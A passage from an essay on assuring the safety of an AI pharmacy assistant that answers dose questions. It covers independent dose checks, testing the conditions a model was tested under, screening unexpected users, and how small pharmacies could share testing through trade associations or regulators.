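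The remedy is a check that works differently, such as conventional software that looks up the drug in the customer's question and compares the dose in the answer with an official table. This software would not share the model's tendency to judge drugs by the endings of their names, but it could share other weaknesses, for example if the table and the leaflets came from the same outdated database.

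The chain should also measure the checker on the model's real errors, since injected errors may not include the confusions that the checker and model share. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, pharmacists would have to review about 20,000 answers to find 100 errors. If the checker missed 28 of them instead of the expected 10, the chain would have good reason to suspect that the two share a weakness.

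### Uses that nobody can list

Model providers, like developers of other components built out of context, can't foresee every product that will contain their model or every customer of those products. They can avoid much of this difficulty by describing conditions instead of products. For example, a provider can measure how the model behaves when a question omits a fact, when two documents conflict or when a name is misspelled, without knowing anything about pharmacies. It can state which conditions it tested and treat the rest as untested. The integrator then decides which conditions arise in its own product.

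The integrator can't list every context either, but it can limit the contexts in which the assistant gives a dose. The pharmacy's assistant could ask who will take the medicine and continue only if the answer describes an adult customer. It would refer everyone else to a pharmacist, including people in situations the chain didn't anticipate.

This caution creates more work for pharmacists. If the screen redirects 90 percent of the unplanned questions but also turns away 1 percent of the planned ones, pharmacists receive 27,800 extra questions a year, or about 76 a day. If they can't answer promptly, some customers will guess at the answer.

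The chain can read a sample of its logs to estimate how many questions are unplanned. It would expect to find about 20 in 1,000 questions. That figure is probably too low, because a father who asks only for "the ibuprofen dose" looks like any other customer. The error could matter a lot, since each extra percentage point of unplanned questions adds about 100 hazardous answers a year.

Some uncertainty will remain after all this work. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, consider it unavoidable when systems and their surroundings are complex. They recommend repeatedly revising the safety argument and being open about how strong it is. For the pharmacy, that means using field reports about unexpected users to revise the hazard analysis, not just to correct a single answer.

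### Integrators who can't run the tests

A large chain could run these tests, but a single pharmacy probably couldn't. To show that fewer than one answer in 10,000 is hazardous, it would need to review about 30,000 representative answers without finding a hazardous one. At a minute each, this would take a pharmacist 500 hours. If the pharmacy's customers asked 10,000 questions a year, it would have to review three years' worth of answers.

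Small integrators could share the work through a trade association that maintains one tested assistant, with a common leaflet collection and dose check, for all its members. Ciliberto and colleagues propose something similar for their contracts, with reusable modules that include proofs and the conditions under which the proofs hold. Each pharmacy would then only have to confirm that it meets the conditions, for example that it hasn't changed the assistant's instructions or added its own documents.

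Regulators could also spread knowledge. McDermid and colleagues suggest that national AI regulators study general-purpose models and advise industry regulators, who know the products but lack the capacity to study the models. A medicines regulator could then tell every pharmacy that a model mixes up drug names, so that each one doesn't have to discover the problem itself.

Sharing concentrates the risk, because a defect in the common dose check would affect every member at once. The association would need to be able to switch off the assistant everywhere and to collect field reports from all its members. The larger number of customers would then help, because a problem that occurs once in ten years at one pharmacy would occur about ten times a year across a hundred similar pharmacies.

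A pharmacy that can't join such a scheme could offer a simpler product that finds the right leaflet and displays it unchanged. This would remove the model's errors in summarising, but not the risk of a wrong dose for a child, so the pharmacy would still have to ask on screen who the medicine is for. If it can't test even this simpler product, it should leave questions about doses to its pharmacists.
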